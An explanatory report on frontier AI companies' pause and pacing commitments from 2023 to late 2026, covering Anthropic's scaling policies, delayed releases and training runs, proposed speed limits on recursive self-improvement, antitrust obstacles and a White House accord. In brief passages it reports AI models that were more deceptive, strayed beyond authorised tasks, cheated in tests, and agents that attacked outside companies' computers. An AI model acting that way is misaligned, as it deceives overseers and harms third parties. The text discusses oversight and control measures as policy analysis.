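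Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of 2023 were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it passed half of a set of tests of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse.

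Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective computing power (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and also every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning early, so that training wouldn't pass a dangerous level between one test and the next. Its response would depend on what the tests found:

| Finding | Anthropic's promised response | Condition for resuming training |
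|---|---|---|
| The model shows warning signs, and the next level's protections are ready. | Switch on the protections. | The protections are active. |
| The protections aren't ready, but closer study shows that the test was too cautious. | Pause and write better tests. | The company has updated its policy. |
| The protections aren't ready, and the model is close to the next level. | Pause. | The company has defined the next level and put its security measures in place. |
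| The model has already passed the next level. | Lock away its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) and consider deleting them. | None given |

The pause therefore had no fixed length. Customers would keep the models they already had, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

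But Anthropic wrote the tests and judged the results itself, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2023 policy also let the company loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. Otherwise, Anthropic could not use a rival's dangerous model to justify one of its own. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy's second version, from 2024, had a broader exception in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025.

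Anthropic never announced a pause under these rules. In May 2025 it could no longer show that its newest model was below level 3 for chemical and biological weapons, but it had the protections ready, so it activated them and continued. Earlier that month it had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by customers was the likelier danger. That may well be right, but a company that sets its own standard can always change it in order to comply.

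### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes the level 3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security against hackers working for most governments, are now only recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

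Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. The company had expected clear thresholds, but its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low. Those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished. Anthropic added that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that the highest levels might also require security that no company could achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

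Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewriting. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old promise was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had passed the next threshold, it might have to stop for years, so it was under enormous pressure to find that the model hadn't. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it. He also says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a main aim when he helped METR to develop such policies in 2023. The policies were meant to make companies work harder on safety and to try out rules that governments could later adopt.

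Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. So the company gave up the promise just as it began to look hard to keep. He thinks it was better to do this early and openly than at the last moment. That is a good defence of the timing, but it is also a reason not to rely on similar promises in future.

Anthropic's new policy still includes two conditional promises to delay. Both concern a model that could produce two years of AI progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it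 has contained the risk as well as they have. Neither promise is likely to apply while several companies are within months of each other and know little about each other's unreleased models.

### What the critics answered

One commenter on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed the commenter's warnings that Anthropic could never meet the higher security standard and would change it instead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

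In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark blamed the companies for the race, arguing that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This is a strong reply to Anthropic's main reason, because a company that can't be careful alone should want a law that makes its rivals careful too. Williams and Freund likewise thought that Anthropic had done less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for.

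Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also liked the new risk reports, which the company must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public outcry, but disclosing high risk in a long report probably won't.

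### The argument over stopping alone

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, and warned that full recursive self-improvement may follow. The company said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. It wrote that a pause by one company could begin immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was in front without starting the wider public discussion that is needed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some sceptics saw the warning as business strategy.

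Karnofsky also thinks that, in today's politics, a company that stopped alone to raise the alarm would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He argues that a company is more persuasive when it is winning, just as the player who is ahead can most credibly offer a draw.

People who favour an AI company stopping on its own argue that politicians could less easily dismiss its warnings as marketing if it were giving up billions of dollars. A stop of a few months also wouldn't let distant rivals catch up, and in Gan's scenario followers slow down when they have less to copy. But if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google could take the lead almost at once.

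In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, a decision both sides can cite. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, Claudia Plattner, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute, so holding back a model can get a government's attention. But the danger was specific, and outsiders could examine the software flaws the model had found. Officials have much less to examine when the warning is that some future model might escape control. The failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 showed that a drastic step achieves little without evidence.

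A company that stopped alone would therefore be more convincing if outside evaluators confirmed the danger and the company asked governments for a specific rule. But a company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince others that they are dangerous. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone. Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high more than nine months after it switched on its level 3 protections, despite running a large controlled trial.

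A company that leaves the race as a warning might prompt governments to act, but it also gives up its chance of building a safer AI first. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a careful newcomer, that the company has a 25% chance of winning, and that its AI would carry a 15% risk of disaster and anyone else's 30%. The total risk is 26.25% if the company continues and 30% if it stops for good and nothing else changes. If government action would cut the risk to 10%, stopping is safer when it makes such action at least 19 percentage points more likely. If the company's presence in the race also raises its rivals' risk from 30% to 32%, an increase of about 11 points in the likelihood of government action is enough.

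These numbers are invented, and Karnofsky would dispute the direction of the effect, since he thinks a stop today might make government action less likely. But under this calculation, a stop can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to work. Pointing out that others will carry on is not enough to argue against stopping, because the case also depends on how governments would react.

Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right for a company in some future circumstances, and has a private document about what those might be, but he doubts that anyone could define them reliably in advance. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind, so outsiders can't hold the company to this statement the way they could, at least in principle, hold it to the 2023 policy.

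### Two models held back from the public

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic reported that in the first weeks the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws, faster than people could fix them. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

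The general public waited about two months for a model of the same class, which Anthropic released on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Anthropic gave up some sales in the meantime, but its own researchers already had Mythos. In a March survey of 130 of them, the typical answer was that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the true gain was smaller. The restriction reduced the danger of misuse without slowing Anthropic's development of the next model, and it kept a useful research tool from most competitors.

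Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

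A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned. It cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but it seems to have kept its place among the leaders despite this delay. The delay may even have helped its business, since reliable agents are easier to sell.

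### Anthropic delays its next training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the first large stage of training, for its next Claude model. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the start moved from November to January. The company wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that no particular incident caused the delay and that Anthropic might extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

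Delaying training goes further than withholding a finished model, because nobody can steal or lose control of a model that doesn't exist yet. But Anthropic didn't stop all capability research. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化*, reports that smaller projects continued and would make up for some of the lost progress. During the delay, staff would clean up training data, fix security weaknesses and build a computing cluster with tightly restricted access for sensitive models.

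Anthropic also began an experiment to address recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

By itself, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, while a 90-day wait would allow only four. A two-week wait makes little difference while a new model takes months to train, especially since researchers can keep using the previous one. It would matter much more if AI could build its successor within days. According to 凤凰网, Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks neither wait is enough. The article also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved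 nearly twice as fast over the past year as before, mostly because the company was using its own AI for research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered important, saying it was commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors didn't panic, but the rise is weak evidence that they liked the delay. Nolan recounts that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which could also have raised the price. A morning's trading also can't show how many customers or employees the company might lose if a rival pulled ahead.

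All three delays were short enough for the companies to bear. The companies kept selling their existing models and continued other research, and each chose when its own delay would end. No company has stopped for six months or a year, or held back while a rival released a clearly better model. Anthropic may face a harder decision in January if its security still isn't good enough and its competitors have started training their next models.

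## Proposals for joint slowing, September to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for a way for AI companies to slow down together. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Nolan (2026) put the number of signatories above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

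Mowshowitz quotes the employees' letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees saw a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the technical or political tools to slow everyone down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

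They wanted a way to slow AI development but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The 2023 letter had instead demanded a verifiable pause when nobody knew how to verify one. The newer request is easier to sign because people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that slowing down should be possible.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If that were exactly right, a promise to slow down would only work with penalties, since every company would gain by breaking it. The employees' wording fits a trust dilemma better, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the others would. In that case, reliable checks might be enough to make the promise hold. But a company that meant to cheat would also say it was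 willing to slow down, so the statement alone can't establish which game the companies are playing.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is more capable but no better aligned might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he wants every frontier company to act as if the July incident had been its own.

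Outsiders can check the second reason more easily than the first, because METR published an investigation of the incident, while the best evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research is inside the companies. That is partly why Amodei's plan begins with access for outsiders.

Amodei's first step is to let outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and he asked governments to require it of the other companies.

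In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each works within an agreed scope, and that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. Both arrangements are weaker than bank supervision. A bank supervisor works for the government and can order changes, whereas METR can only report, and only for as long as the company gives it access. Companies can also limit what the reports disclose, as Anthropic did when it made cuts to METR's findings on the progress of Anthropic's models.

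The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, to the extent that they can verify it. Amodei would keep the export controls on chips in the meantime, and he doesn't insist that the steps happen in order.

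He accepts that the second step can't go far without the third. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Suppose that the lead is *L* months, that American companies slow to a fraction *f* of their normal speed, and that Chinese companies don't slow at all. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month, so it lasts

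*L* / (1 − *f*)

months. By the end of that time the Americans are exactly *L* months behind their original schedule, whatever speed they chose. With the three-month lead that Raschka measured between published models, half speed is possible for six months and three-quarter speed for a year. Either way, safety researchers gain three months. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two".

This may be too pessimistic, because unreleased American models, export controls and slower copying could all lengthen the US lead over China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills to restrain China and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If the controls do less than he expects, most of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China.

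### The replies

Three rivals answered on the same day. Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, although he had stayed out of the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed at lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and added that "the details need working through". The three replies gave no speed, starting date or condition for slowing down, and Berkowitz wondered whether the three agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman was more definite about the first step, saying that OpenAI would match it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

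President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He accepted that guardrails were possible, but blamed the calls for a slowdown on "negative forces" that he said were predicting things that wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, NPR).

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, promoted the argument that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His challenge is a reasonable test of the companies' sincerity but a poor way to judge whether a joint slowdown is a good idea, because in a trust dilemma even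 a sincere company may find it too risky to go first. Anthropic partly met the challenge in November, when it announced a delay to its next training run.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

The state lawmakers who led the drafting of three AI safety laws had asked for something more direct than the employees had. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent one. But American law restricts agreements between competitors.

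The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If carmakers agree to build fewer cars, courts condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. An agreement to improve a product more slowly closely resembles this, because customers get less than competition would have given them. In 1969 the US government sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by accepting a court order against such agreements.

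A good motive does little to protect an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Court replied that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing otherwise.

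A company may still slow down by itself, and it may copy a rival's public decision as long as the two haven't agreed on it. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law, real and perceived, discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause raises the problem in its sharpest form. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause after tests find dangerous abilities, and names antitrust law as a particular obstacle. The general law suggests that the risk differs a great deal between them:

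| How the pause comes about | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. | Low, if they really decide separately |
| Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. | High |
| Developers agree to pause if any model fails a shared auditor's tests. | Considerable, because they have still agreed to stop together |
| A law requires tests, and a pause if they find dangerous abilities. | Very low |

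Amodei knew about the problem and asked for a narrow waiver covering talks about safety. He wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part in the discussions but would have to mediate "or at least enable" them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. They may both be right, because agreeing on a maximum speed restricts what companies sell, while sharing a test or reporting an incident doesn't.

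On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public exchange of 12 September, and that the agreement makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

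The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer acknowledges the danger. He told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements between companies control its safety.

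The plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed, and courts don't infer one just because competitors behave alike. Four executives who praise a general direction without setting terms haven't obviously agreed to anything. However, the suit could discourage a slowdown even if it fails, because if the companies negotiated the missing terms now, they would create the evidence the plaintiffs lack.

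Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption might shelter an ordinary cartel, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily go on to discuss prices. Guidance carries less of that risk, but it only covers what regulators themselves would challenge, so subscribers could still sue. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing tests and incident reports, but an agreement on speed would need an act of Congress. If Congress was willing to pass one, it could instead set the speed limit itself, which would remove most of the antitrust problem.

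### The accord and the hotline

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it.) The two-page text calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

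1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. It watches for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure its models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
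4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company can advance. A company that finds a problem is supposed to fix it but can keep training in the meantime. The final check is a committee of the company's own board, and OpenAI's board found in 2023 that its formal power did little against opposition from staff and investors. Basu reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

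The accord doesn't solve the antitrust problem either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices couldn't excuse themselves by showing that government officials knew and tacitly approved. Meetings about audit standards are probably legally safe, but a secret understanding about release dates wouldn't be, even if the companies reached it at a meeting the president had encouraged.

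Amodei's third step made a little progress in the same month. During Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. But by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

A hotline is still worth having. If one country's AI agents accidentally attacked computers in the other, its government could explain the accident before the other side retaliated. That would reduce the danger of war that worried Katzke and Futerman. But neither government would learn from the hotline how fast the other was developing AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and took nine more years to agree on the first limits on their long-range missiles.

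### Five principles and a leaked bill

By 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay, he wanted a law. Amodei lists five principles for it:

- Developers have to assess the risks of their models.
- They have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Evaluators work inside the companies.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- The law paces the frontier of AI as a whole.

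The speed limit is the most specific restriction. After a company trained a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. The wait would apply automatically, without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

A wait limits how often models can improve their successors but not how much they improve them. If each new model represents twice the effective computing power of the last, the four rounds a year that a 90-day wait allows would produce a 16-fold increase. If each represents four times as much, the increase would be 256-fold. A company could also make many small improvements, none of them big enough to count as a much stronger model, so a law would have to require measuring the total gain since the last wait. As with Casar's proposed ban on recursive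 self-improvement, counting chips wouldn't be enough to check compliance, so enforcing the limit would depend on the evaluators inside the companies.

Anthropic had already been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It differs from the November essay in several ways:

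| Subject | Leaked bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They would need no licence. | They would work inside companies, with access like an employee's. |
| Restraint on a model | The government could block one only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. | A wait would apply automatically before a much stronger model helped to build the next. |
| State laws | The bill would override some of them. | States could go further than federal law in most areas. |

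The rule about blocking a model matters most. Under the leaked bill, the government would have to prove that a model posed an imminent danger before blocking it, so it couldn't block a model in Karnofsky's grey zone, which nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. An automatic wait would at least delay the use of such a model in research, though it wouldn't stop the company from selling it.

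Anthropic said the leaked wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. In its earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had already promised that any override of state laws would be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. But the override would still have stopped them from adding to the federal rules on catastrophic risk. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" for safety. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

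These concessions are substantial but only an outline. A company that operates nationwide usually prefers one set of rules and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic's lobbyists will influence the wording of a bill more than an essay will, and the October draft is a reason to read that wording closely.

### Objections to pacing

Karpf's objection to Amodei's first essay, that the industry shouldn't police itself, applies more strongly to the accord, which leaves everything to the companies, than to the essays, in which Amodei asks for laws. But Amodei also has unusual influence over what the laws contain, and his company has a great deal to lose. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for potential shareholders laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". He adds that, on the day of the accord, the *New York Times*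 reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

Altman has reduced the pressure somewhat by postponing OpenAI's share sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who will also want a return.

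Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is partly right. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing because developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes it easier to accept than a unilateral pause, but it is also how a cartel works. If every leading company spends less on new models and none loses customers to another, they all become more profitable. Expensive audits would add to the leading companies' advantage, since small companies can less easily afford them.

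But slowing down doesn't always protect the leaders. A limit that applies only to the most capable models restrains the companies that build them and gives smaller companies time to catch up. Whether incumbents gain depends on whether a law limits the frontier itself or the number of companies allowed to approach it. Amodei's speed limit applies to the frontier, though it would also slow the followers if each company's wait depended on its own last model rather than on the frontier.

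Other critics think the steps are far too weak. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are so large, and he thinks developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts the last point more than he argues for it. The critics who find the steps too weak say the essays treat the danger as something that good management and moderate caution can reduce to an acceptable level. They argue that if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, waiting 90 days between models only slightly delays the same outcome. They prefer a ban like the one Sanders and Casar have proposed.

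A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety and published on 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter.

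The accusation is hard to dismiss, since Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field and that AI is helping to build its successors at Anthropic too. He would answer with his "race to the top" argument, that somebody has to show that careful development is possible. The statement doesn't settle what Anthropic should do instead. Its signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, so they can agree that the company's words and actions conflict but disagree about which it should change. The statement also doesn't compare Anthropic with other companies, which matters to anyone who expects one of them to build powerful AI regardless.

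### How much time is left

All these proposals need time to take effect, and forecasters now think there is less of it left. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before the update, the forecaster with the earliest estimate gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update's estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

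The project's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, which is weak support for a date. A group that moves its forecast so far in one update may also move it back. But similar evidence persuaded Amodei, and the project doesn't sell AI models. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it doesn't imply that slowing down would fail.

If the forecast is roughly right, the usual speed of lawmaking is a serious problem. The European Union took almost three years to pass its AI Act. The next US Congress meets in January 2027 and would have a few months to pass a law, set up an agency or choose evaluators, and define a "much stronger" model. A 90-day rule that took effect in July 2027 would make any company wait at most twice before the end of the year. The companies could start sooner by acting separately, as Anthropic has, but without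 any assurance that their rivals were waiting too.
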